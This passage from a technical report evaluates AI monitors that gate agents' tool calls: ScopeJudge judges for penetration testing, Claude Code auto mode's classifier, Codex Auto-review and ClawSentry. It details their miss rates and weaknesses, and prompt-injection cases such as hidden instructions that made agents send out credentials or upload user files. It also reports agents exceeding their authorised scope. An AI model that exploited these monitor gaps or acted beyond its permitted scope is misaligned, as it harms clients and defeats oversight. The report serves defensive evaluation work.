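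A team choosing a judge should therefore test the model and the context together. The request is the smallest useful context, and it contains no text from the system under attack. The team should add more context only if it improves that particular model's judgments, as the earlier calls did for GLM-5.2.

Price was not closely related to accuracy either. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had a higher best F1 than Opus at about a third of the cost. Opus cost more with the fixed policy alone ($6.79 per 1,000 calls) than with the request added ($4.20), presumably because it wrote longer reasoning when it had less information.

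### Where the experts disagreed

All five testers agreed on 88.1% of the calls, but much of this agreement could be chance because violations are rare. Two people who each flagged 7.7% of calls at random would agree on about 86% of all calls, mostly by both letting the same call pass. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 overall and ranged from 0.50 for the pair of testers who agreed least to 0.76 for the pair who agreed most.

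The panel disagreed on the other 11.9% of calls, about 583, which is more than the 377 that the majority considered violations. Such disagreement can arise from the wording of the instructions. The helpdesk instructions, for example, describe a review "focused on read access to tickets visible to this account". A cautious tester could take this to rule out trying to open a hidden ticket, although the task's designers meant to allow it.

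Disagreements about single calls add up over a long run. When Caldwell and colleagues asked the same five testers whether each of the 100 whole runs contained at least one violation, the testers all agreed on only 68. If a client and a testing firm argued over whether a finished job contained a violation, each could find a competent tester who agreed with them.

To compare the judges with people, the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the other four. The testers' F1 scores averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. GLM-5.2's 0.66 is below that average but slightly above the lowest tester's score. The comparison is approximate because the researchers scored the judges against the majority of all five testers rather than four.

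GLM-5.2's errors were mostly false alarms. When it could see everything, it caught 86% of the violations, but only 53% of its flags were correct. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, because a call counts as legitimate even if two of the five testers considered it out of scope. When Dreadnode's later judge reviewed finished runs, nearly all its false alarms were on runs the experts had disagreed about. *ScopeJudge* gives no such breakdown for single calls, so it is hard to tell how many of the false alarms a client would consider mistakes.

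*StepGuard (2026)*, which describes another model that checks tool calls before they run, may help explain the rest. Of that model's 307 false alarms, 134 concerned harmless uses of sensitive tools. Penetration testers use sensitive tools constantly, so a judge that bases its decisions on the tool rather than on what the tester is permitted to do will interrupt a lot of legitimate work. StepGuard also missed 268 violations, for more varied reasons, including misjudged authorisation and harm that built up over several steps.

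### Two settings, counted out

Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier calls for teams that care about cost, and Claude Opus 4.8 with only the request for high-stakes work where a miss is unacceptable. Applied to all 4,897 calls, the published rates work out roughly as follows.

| | GLM-5.2 with earlier calls | Opus 4.8 with request only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of about 377 | 329 | 355 |
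| Violations missed | 48 | 22 |
| False alarms | 322 | 566 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $3.22 | $4.20 |

Opus catches 26 more violations and raises 244 more false alarms, or roughly nine for each extra violation caught. Whether the extra catches justify the extra alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bug bounty hunter who could face prosecution for one forbidden scan would probably accept nine needless interruptions to avoid it, but a company testing its own spare servers might not.

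The interruptions matter far more than the difference in price. In an average run of 49 calls, GLM-5.2 would stop the agent between six and seven times, about half of them wrongly, while Opus would stop it about nine times, nearly six of them wrongly. Checking that run costs about 16 cents with GLM-5.2 and 21 cents with Opus, which is comparable to the 23 cents it cost Dreadnode's later judge to review a finished run.

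Neither setting makes a run safe by itself. GLM-5.2 missed 48 violations, almost one for every two runs, and Opus missed 22, about one for every five runs. The tasks were designed to produce violations, and the misses may cluster in a few runs. Still, these averages suggest that a client who has been promised no out-of-scope actions needs something besides the judge, such as network rules that block addresses outside the agreed range.

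### When violations are rare

A judge's precision can be calculated for any base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate calls that the judge flags. GLM-5.2 with earlier calls flagged 322 of about 4,520 legitimate calls, or 7.1%.

If violations made up 0.1% of calls instead of 7.7%, and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, 100,000 calls would include 100 violations. GLM-5.2 would catch about 87 of them, but it would also flag about 7,100 of the 99,900 legitimate calls. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 1%, and a reviewer would have to clear about 80 false alarms for every real violation it caught. The Opus setting's precision would be slightly lower, at under 1%.

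For half its flags to be correct at that base rate, GLM-5.2 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, some 80 times lower than its actual rate. Better recall would hardly help, because a judge that caught all 100 violations with the same false-alarm rate would still raise 7,100 false alarms.

Other monitors also lose precision when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution (2026)* describes an agent failure detector with a precision between 0.97 and 0.99 on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. The paper calculates that precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did. It recommends setting a detector's threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. The *ScopeJudge* judges answer only yes or no, so an operator has no threshold to adjust and has to change the model, the context or the policy instead.

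The 0.1% figure is illustrative and was not measured in real penetration tests. Some evidence from coding suggests that serious misbehaviour is even rarer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' trajectories over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one in 10,000. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned behaviour rather than breaches of a client's scope, and the alert count leaves out anything the monitor missed.

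Assuming a constant false-alarm rate is probably too pessimistic. *ScopeBench* tasks lead agents to the boundary of what they are permitted to do and leave them nothing useful to do within it. In an ordinary job, more of the calls would be plainly harmless, and a judge should be less likely to flag those by mistake. Precision would then fall less steeply than the formula predicts, though *ScopeBench* can't show by how much.

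A second check on flagged calls can remove some of the false alarms. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation (2026)* tested this on agents doing tasks such as searching email. A model reconsidered each flagged call and could overrule the flag. It wrongly released only 1 of 238 malicious calls, and it cut the share of harmless calls that stayed flagged by 8.4 percentage points, from about 26.5%. This is a good result, since it removed about a third of the false alarms with almost no loss of safety, but the same reduction would still leave more than 4,700 false alarms in the example above.

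The effect of a false alarm also depends on who receives the denial. Reviewers who receive every flag, including 7,100 false alarms, have a reason to stop reading them. If the software instead returns the denial to the agent, the agent loses a step and can try another permitted route, and no reviewer is needed. *ScopeJudge* leaves open how to decide which denials a person should review.

### What a replay cannot measure

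The 377 violations came from about 74 runs, or roughly five in each. In a live system, refusing the first violation might have prevented the rest or led the agent to try a different forbidden route. The replay can't show which would have happened, or how often a false alarm would have made an agent abandon legitimate work. *ScopeBench* could be used to test both, and Caldwell and colleagues list comparing such controls among its main intended uses, but they ran the agents in their own experiments without a gate.

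Each judge answered each question once, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the calls were independent, the margin of error on GLM-5.2's 87% recall would be about 3 percentage points either way. The actual margin is wider because the calls come in groups from only 100 runs. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus in the two recommended settings is large enough to take fairly seriously, but the gap between GLM-5.2 with earlier calls and GLM-5.2 with everything is not.

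The professional testers who labelled the calls were among the paper's authors. They were qualified, but as colleagues they may agree on where a boundary lies, and testers at another firm would not share their view. All the tasks were in English, and most concerned web applications. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, also served as agents in some of the runs, so they occasionally judged calls made by the same model.

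The judges faced no hostile input, so the researchers say the results should be read as an upper limit on how well judges can safely perform with the larger contexts. This strengthens the case for the request-only setting, whose accuracy doesn't depend on text an outsider could have written.

Some violations may also escape any judge that rules on calls one at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny (2026)* argues that a series of individually permitted actions can be impermissible as a whole, and proves that for one class of violation even a monitor that sees the complete run will fail. Its example is an agent that shares somebody's free and busy times and must not let the private reason for an appointment affect what it shares. To detect a leak, an auditor has to compare runs that differ only in that reason. The paper proves that monitoring has this gap but does not show that agents commonly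 leak this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in the paper's own test.

### From the benchmark to a product

Dreadnode's *AgentJudge*, a monitoring feature that offers the same five amounts of context, adds a category that *ScopeJudge* lacks, for calls that are in scope but need someone's approval. Its judge can permit a call, deny it, or refer it to the operator, but it refers only the kinds of action that the operator has marked in advance. The ready-made rules for a standard penetration test, for instance, require approval before an agent tries to extend its privileges to a whole domain. When the judge is merely unsure, it denies the call. This keeps the number of referrals predictable, but someone must have foreseen which actions would be dangerous.

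By default, the software gives the judge the request and the earlier calls, and returns denials to the agent with a reason. The documentation recommends the same two judges as the paper, but its sample commands use Claude Haiku 4.5. In *ScopeJudge*, Haiku with the earlier calls caught about 224 of the 377 violations and raised about 628 false alarms. It missed more violations and raised more false alarms than either recommended setting. *AgentJudge* supplies more detailed rules than the benchmark did, which may help, but a team that copied the examples without reading the recommendations could get a much weaker monitor than it expected.

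A live gate also needs a rule for when the judge gives no usable answer. In the benchmark, this happened in about 1,400 of 195,880 decisions, which the researchers left out of the scores. *AgentJudge* normally ends the agent's turn when its judge fails. But if the judge model's login credentials are rejected, the software switches the judge off for the rest of the session and lets later calls run unchecked. Dreadnode says this avoids endless retries. For a team working on a client's live systems, it would be safer to stop the agent until somebody fixes the login.

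## Claude Code auto mode: a deployed classifier that blocks actions and returns to the user

The *ScopeJudge* judges evaluated recorded calls. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, makes the same kind of decision on live work and has a rule for when to ask the user. Anthropic built it for software development rather than penetration testing, but it is still a useful case because it replaced a setup that a cautious security team might try first, in which a person approves every command.

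### What happened when people approved every command

Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, so they did refuse things when they read them. They also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

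Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers who had seen few requests still missed about five dangerous commands in six. They worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a professional on a client's network.

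People evidently heed some warnings more than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed browser telemetry on more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Requests to approve an agent's commands seem to be among the warnings that get little attention.

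*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among the rest (43%). These self-reported figures show only an association, but they give little reason to expect that security training alone would fix the problem.

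Some requests also give the user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command whose effect was hard to work out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary request uses up attention the user will need for a later, dangerous one. On that view, a monitor that sends 500 requests a day may be less safe than one that sends five.

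### Which calls the classifier judges

Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The user's own rules apply first and can allow a call, block it or make Claude Code ask the user. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory, apart from a few protected locations. All other calls, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the judge model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code suspends broad user rules such as "allow any Python command", because they would let the riskiest calls skip the classifier.

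The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups) and the proposed call. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool outputs because either could mislead the classifier. This is close to the *ScopeJudge* setting with the request and earlier calls. A separate program scans the tool outputs and adds a warning for the agent when one looks like an attempt to hijack it.

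Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less context. Adding the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had clearly asked for. In *ScopeJudge*, by contrast, judges without the request let almost everything through. The difference is probably due to auto mode's policy, which has more than twenty specific prohibitions and so gives the classifier reasons to block an action even when it can't see what the user asked for.

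Those prohibitions cover four groups of actions: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier checks whether the call matches a prohibition, then whether an exception applies, and then whether the user authorised this particular action.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model looks at the same material again, and reasons before deciding, only if the first stage objects. When the main agent hands work to another agent, the classifier also checks the assignment, because the second agent would treat it as a user's instruction and everything in it would look authorised.

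### Three denials in a row

A denial normally goes back to the agent. In the original design, the agent received the reason and was told to look for a safer route without working around the block. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that most sessions now return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This gives less help to an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it also tells an uncooperative agent less about how to reword its request. The user sees a notification and can allow a retry from a list of recent denials.

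If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows the user an ordinary approval dialog. Approving the action resumes auto mode. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps running until it triggers a dialog itself.

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so a session would need about 5,000 checked calls to produce 20 false alarms. A dialog therefore usually indicates a persistent problem: the agent may keep pursuing something forbidden, or the classifier may not have been told that a server belongs to the company. Anthropic considers missing information about the company's systems the usual cause, and the dialog is an easy way to discover it.

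But the count is a poor measure of danger. A blocked attempt to erase a production database counts the same as a blocked upload to an unfamiliar but harmless site, and neither alone brings up the dialog. A violation that the classifier allows isn't counted. If a team wants a person to see the most harmful actions first, it needs a rule based on how much harm a mistake could cause.

Nobody is there to answer a dialog during an unattended run, so Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. The new behaviour suits a long programming job, but in an overnight penetration test it would leave an agent with 20 refusals still working on a client's systems, so the older behaviour seems safer there. Auto mode is more cautious than Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* in one respect, since it denies the action if the classifier fails to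 give a usable verdict.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees. To measure misses, it collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than the user wanted, and generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data outside. The 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

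In a later exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to manage computer systems, such as cancelling a stale job for a particular ticket, and placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The table shows only the actions that reached the classifier in their test.

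| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | not reported |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 91 | 70% | 32% |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Much of it comes from the second stage, which lowers false alarms at the expense of more misses. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, compared with 0.4% for the full system. If one call in a thousand were a violation and the full system's rates held, about one flag in six would be correct. For the GLM-5.2 setting in *ScopeJudge*, it would be about one in eighty, although its false-alarm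 rate comes from much harder tasks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, it sometimes treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

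Ji and colleagues point out that their 70% miss rate doesn't contradict the 17%, because their test deliberately made the limits of authorisation hard to see. But a penetration test often has an excluded machine next to a permitted one, so the 70% figure may be the better guide for a client whose scope is vague. A clear scope should help. The *ScopeJudge* tasks also put agents close to a boundary but stated it in the instructions, and GLM-5.2 caught 87% of violations with similar context.

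In Ji and colleagues' test, 81% of the unsafe actions went through, counting those that skipped the classifier. Some were edits to files that controlled running jobs or stored data. Auto mode allows edits in the working directory because a developer can review and undo them later. This is reasonable for source code but not for a file that controls a live system.

The classifier can also miss harm when a harmless-looking command starts a harmful program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave agents 102 tasks in which a project's own tool would destroy a file. With auto mode on, 63% of the tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, the share fell to 7%. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a judge model what changed before keeping the result. The researchers ran both the classifier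 and Caper's judge on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 63% may not hold for auto mode with its usual Anthropic model. Caper would help less in a penetration test, because nobody can roll back what a command has done to a client's remote server.

### When attack commands are the job

Auto mode's default rules forbid much of a penetration tester's ordinary work. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks scans of neighbouring machines that the agent did not start, attempts to read a host's credentials, and reverse shells, which are connections that give someone elsewhere control of a machine. It lets an agent read and write security-related code as part of its task. The classifier would rarely interrupt a developer fixing a login flaw, but it could repeatedly block a tester trying to exploit that flaw.

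The user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. A general request isn't enough, so "test this network" would probably not authorise a particular attempt to obtain credentials. A penetration test involves many commands that nobody can list in advance, and a user who named each one as it came up would be back to approving every step.

The practical alternative is to change the rules. In its configuration guide, Anthropic describes four levels, all written in plain language. Hard denials block an action whatever the user says. Soft denials block an action unless an exception applies or the user specifically asked for it. Allow rules supply the exceptions, and the classifier uses a description of the environment to identify which systems the organisation trusts.

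A testing firm could write an allow rule for agreed techniques on the client's listed machines, and hard denials for the systems the client has excluded. A rule that simply allowed "security testing" would remove the protection where the scope matters most. The firm would also have to keep the built-in rules explicitly, because a new list replaces them unless it includes a marker that restores them. One built-in hard denial covers sending data outside, so testing whether an intruder could steal data would need a different arrangement.

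The team's scope is safer in the project's instruction file or the settings than in the conversation. The classifier applies limits that the user states in conversation, but Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message that contained the limit. For an absolute exclusion, Anthropic recommends a separate permission rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

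Even with a well-written scope, the classifier can miss that a server falls outside it, because the classifier doesn't read tool outputs. If a scan shows that a newly found server belongs to another company, the agent sees this but the classifier doesn't. The classifier can compare the server's address with a list in the instructions, but it has little basis for applying a phrase such as "our test servers". Claude Code lets an organisation attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read, and a testing firm could use them to record who owns each machine.

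None of the tests in the table involved penetration testing, so a firm that rewrote the rules this way would have to measure the error rates itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each call by hand. The same advice should apply to penetration tests on live systems. But the study of 1,053 testers suggests that manual review adds little if the reviewer sees every command. It is more likely to help if the reviewer gets only a few requests, each with an explanation of what the action would affect.

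### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

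Unlike auto mode's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs and can look up missing information, though it doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. In a penetration test, it could read a scan result naming a server's owner, but it would also be exposed to text written by outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The second limit counts only recent denials, so occasional false alarms in a long session don't add up as they do towards auto mode's limit of 20.

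Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, and approved 99.1% of the real requests in a sample that users had approved. The 90.3% is higher than auto mode's 83%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic tested auto mode on real cases. The 0.9% of requests that the reviewer refused may overstate its false-alarm rate, because users approve so many requests that some of those refusals may have been right.

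The testing company Trajectory Labs compared the two products in a study that Anthropic commissioned. It hid hostile instructions in material that the agents read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks off. The software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

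### Limiting what the agent can reach

A probabilistic gate will let some harmful actions through, however well its designers tune it. If auto mode missed 17% of violations independently, an agent that attempted four would have a better than even chance of completing at least one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* accepts this objection and recommends limiting what the agent can reach, to limit the damage a missed action can do.

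In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for the user's consent has little basis for blocking this, because the instruction came from the user. In the tests for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode likewise allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's message. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who had asked for it.

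Limits on access can fail too. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent could contact only approved addresses, but one of these was Anthropic's own service, and hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic had treated the address as safe without considering everything an agent could do with it. The company now accepts requests from the agent's environment only if they carry that session's credentials.

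*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy security chief, applies the same approach to a security team's incident-response agent, which could read logs, post messages and draft documents, but not change production systems. After an upgrade to a newer model, the agent began asking another agent to write a fix for the problem it had found. Nobody had planned for this, but a person still had to review the fix before it reached production. Clinton concludes that teams should limit agents' access rather than rely on what they think the current model can't do.

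A penetration testing agent needs more freedom, because its job is to get into systems. The firm can still restrict the agent's network traffic to the client's agreed addresses and keep unrelated credentials away from it. These limits would have stopped an agent from reaching another company's server, but they wouldn't have helped in the *ScopeJudge* helpdesk case, where the forbidden action took place on a permitted machine.

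## Rules for passing a decision to a human: two published designs

Auto mode asks the user after a set number of refusals, and Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* refers only the kinds of action its operator marked in advance. Neither rule considers how unsure the judge is about a particular action. Two published designs try to account for this uncertainty. One, from October 2025, escalates when a score for risk or uncertainty gets too high. The other, from August 2026, sends unclear actions through one or two model reviews before asking a person.

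### Scores for risk and uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, by Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco (2025), proposes a way for a company to control agents whose tasks nobody foresaw. Its judge model approves a whole task at once, whereas the *ScopeJudge* judges rule on each tool call.

The agent starts by submitting its goal. The judge receives the goal, some fixed principles such as preferring read-only access, and a list of tools, each with a risk score that reflects its importance to the business. It writes out the permissions the task needs and produces one number for the task's risk and another, from 0 to 1, for its uncertainty about its own plan. The task's risk can be the highest score among the tools it uses. If either number exceeds its threshold, a human security officer reviews the request. Otherwise the software issues a temporary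 pass with those permissions.

In the paper's main example, an agent responding to an intrusion asks to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a sandbox for analysis, and build a replacement from the latest backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup 7.0, so the task scores 9.5. The judge rates its uncertainty at 0.75. Both numbers exceed the example thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6, so an analyst reviews the plan and approves a pass that lasts about ten minutes. In a second example, an agent asks to count new sales leads and post the total in a chat channel. The task has a risk score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it goes ahead without review.

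These numbers are illustrative. Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody knows how often the design would escalate to a human or how much it would miss.

The design still has some visible weaknesses. The risk score measures how important a tool is, not whether the agent may use it. In the *ScopeJudge* helpdesk case, the function that reassigns tickets would probably have a low score, so a confident judge would let the agent call it. The two thresholds also work separately. A request scoring 7.9 for risk and 0.59 for uncertainty would go through, while one scoring 8.1 and 0.01 would go to a person, although the first is probably more worrying. Because the design has no automatic refusal, the security officer would have to handle even obviously forbidden requests.

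### Whether a judge knows when it is unsure

An uncertainty threshold is useful only if the judge's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the plans it gives a 10% chance of being wrong are wrong. Fleming and colleagues leave calibration to future work. They suggest measuring uncertainty by running the judge several times, asking several different models, or randomly switching off parts of the model between runs. All three methods measure disagreement, so, like majority votes, they miss mistakes that are repeated across runs or models.

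Evidence from other fields suggests that models estimate their own accuracy poorly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict things such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without information about its likely accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was.

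Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high for one set of online comments.

The models also differed in how readily they escalated at a given accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time at 91% accuracy. A team that switched its judge to another model from the same company could therefore send its reviewers a very different number of cases without changing its policy.

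None of these tasks involved security, the models were mostly small, and the researchers inferred confidence from behaviour instead of asking the models for a number. The results don't show how far off a current security judge's confidence would be, but they do give a team good reason to measure calibration on its own labelled cases before it relies on a threshold.

Instructions and training helped Qwen3.5-9B weigh errors against escalations, but the training did not teach it to estimate its own accuracy. The model chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 62.0% of cases at first, and in 78.8% when the researchers told it that an error carried four times the penalty of escalating and let it reason at length. Training on worked calculations raised this to almost 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. The prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without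 that figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

The judge only has to supply a good estimate, because ordinary software can weigh the costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes this division of work for content moderation. A separate model, trained on past cases, predicts whether the moderating model's answer is correct, and the operators choose the escalation threshold using cases held back from training. They calculate the cost of each review from the time it takes and the reviewer's hourly wage.

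### Three levels of review

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reserves model review for cases that rules can't settle. The system supervises coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, mainly to protect them against malicious skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. The system checks each skill with a mixture of rules and model review before its first use. After that, the agent's actions pass through up to three levels of review.

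At the first level, rules settle the clear cases. Reading an ordinary project file counts as low risk, and pointing a powerful tool at stored credentials counts as critical. The software also gives each action a score:

score = (0.40 × danger + 0.25 × recent risk + 0.15 × distrust of the agent) × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3)

These are the weights for the high-security setting. "Danger" is the highest of the ratings for the tool, its target and the command, because all three often describe the same hazard. "Injection" rates the signs that somebody has planted instructions for the agent. An action with a danger rating of 3 and no other risk scores 1.20, which is the threshold for high risk. An injection rating of 3 would raise the score to 2.04, above the critical threshold of 1.80. The score helps determine the level of review, but a firm rule can override it.

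At the second level, a model looks at the action once, using 25 patterns of known attacks. At the third, a model can spend several turns reading files and the history of the session. Its tools are read-only, so an attacker who misled it couldn't make it run a command. The second level can raise an action's risk rating freely, but it can lower the rating only with a separately checked clearance for that exact action. If the model fails to answer, an action that needed its review does not go ahead.

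In 300 test runs, the first level handled 8,310 events. It sent 1,036 of them (12.5%) to the single model call, and 114 (1.4%) reached the fuller review. These counts leave out 689 package reviews. Including them, there were about 22 model reviews per 100 events, still far below *ScopeJudge*'s one review per call. Penetration tests would probably need more model reviews per event, because a rule can identify a harmless file read more easily than it can determine whether a web request is within a client's scope.

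ClawSentry reduced the success rate of attacks on five agents from 33.5%–49.7% to 9.1%–15.0%. The agents' completion rate fell only from 100% to 98.7% on clean tasks, but it fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points on tasks that came with a malicious package.

The three levels account for only part of ClawSentry's protection. When Wang and colleagues switched off its package review in a 60-case test, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 23.7%. They did not switch off the second or third level, so their results don't show how much either contributed. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks and were not designed to get past ClawSentry.

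ClawSentry can allow an action, block it, or defer it to a person, who should inspect the evidence and decide. But the tests ran unattended, and the software treated every deferral as a block. Wang and colleagues reasonably expect that a reviewer would approve some of the blocked work and so raise the completion rate. A reviewer who approved too readily would also let more attacks through. The Cisco paper has only an imagined analyst who agrees with the judge, so the human step is untested in both designs.

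### What each choice costs

A threshold can be derived from the costs of being wrong. Suppose an action has probability p of being a violation, and a violation that goes ahead causes a loss L. A review costs r, the reviewer catches a share h of violations, and blocking a legitimate action costs B. The expected costs are:

- allow: pL
- escalate: r + p(1 − h)L
- block: (1 − p)B

Escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above r/(hL), and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below (B − r)/(B + (1 − h)L). When p is between those two values, the action should go to a person.

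This example uses a loss of $10,000, a review cost of $20, a catch rate of 0.9, and a cost of $200 for blocking legitimate work. The $20 would pay for ten minutes of review at $120 an hour, the rate Dreadnode assumed for a human grader.

| Probability of a violation | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $21 | $200 |
| 1% | $100 | $30 | $198 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $120 | $180 |
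| 30% | $3,000 | $320 | $140 |

With these figures, a person should review the action if p is between about 0.2% and 15%. Below that range the review isn't worthwhile, and above it the software should refuse the action without asking.

This range depends heavily on the catch rate, h. If fatigue cuts h from 0.9 to 0.3, the range shrinks to between about 0.7% and 2.5%. At 13.6%, the catch rate of testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, it would be 1.5% to 2.0%, and below about 10% there would be no point in asking a human. The catch rate also depends on the threshold, because escalating more cases tires reviewers. A team could track the catch rate by occasionally placing known violations in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

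The lower limit is so small that calibration becomes a practical problem, because a judge would have to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. To check that calls rated at 0.2% are violations that often, a team would need about 5,000 labelled calls with that rating to expect even ten violations. A judge that answers only yes or no doesn't need to make such fine estimates, because a team can measure how often each answer is wrong. The right response to a flag can then depend on the job, even with the same judge. In the earlier example with violations at 0.1% of calls, about 1.2% of GLM-5.2's flags were correct, so flagged calls should go to a person. On the *ScopeJudge* tasks about half were correct, so blocking would be the better choice.

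A single uncertainty threshold doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. If the loss would be ten times larger, a person should step in at one-tenth the probability. The Cisco design could adjust for this by lowering its uncertainty threshold as the risk score rises.

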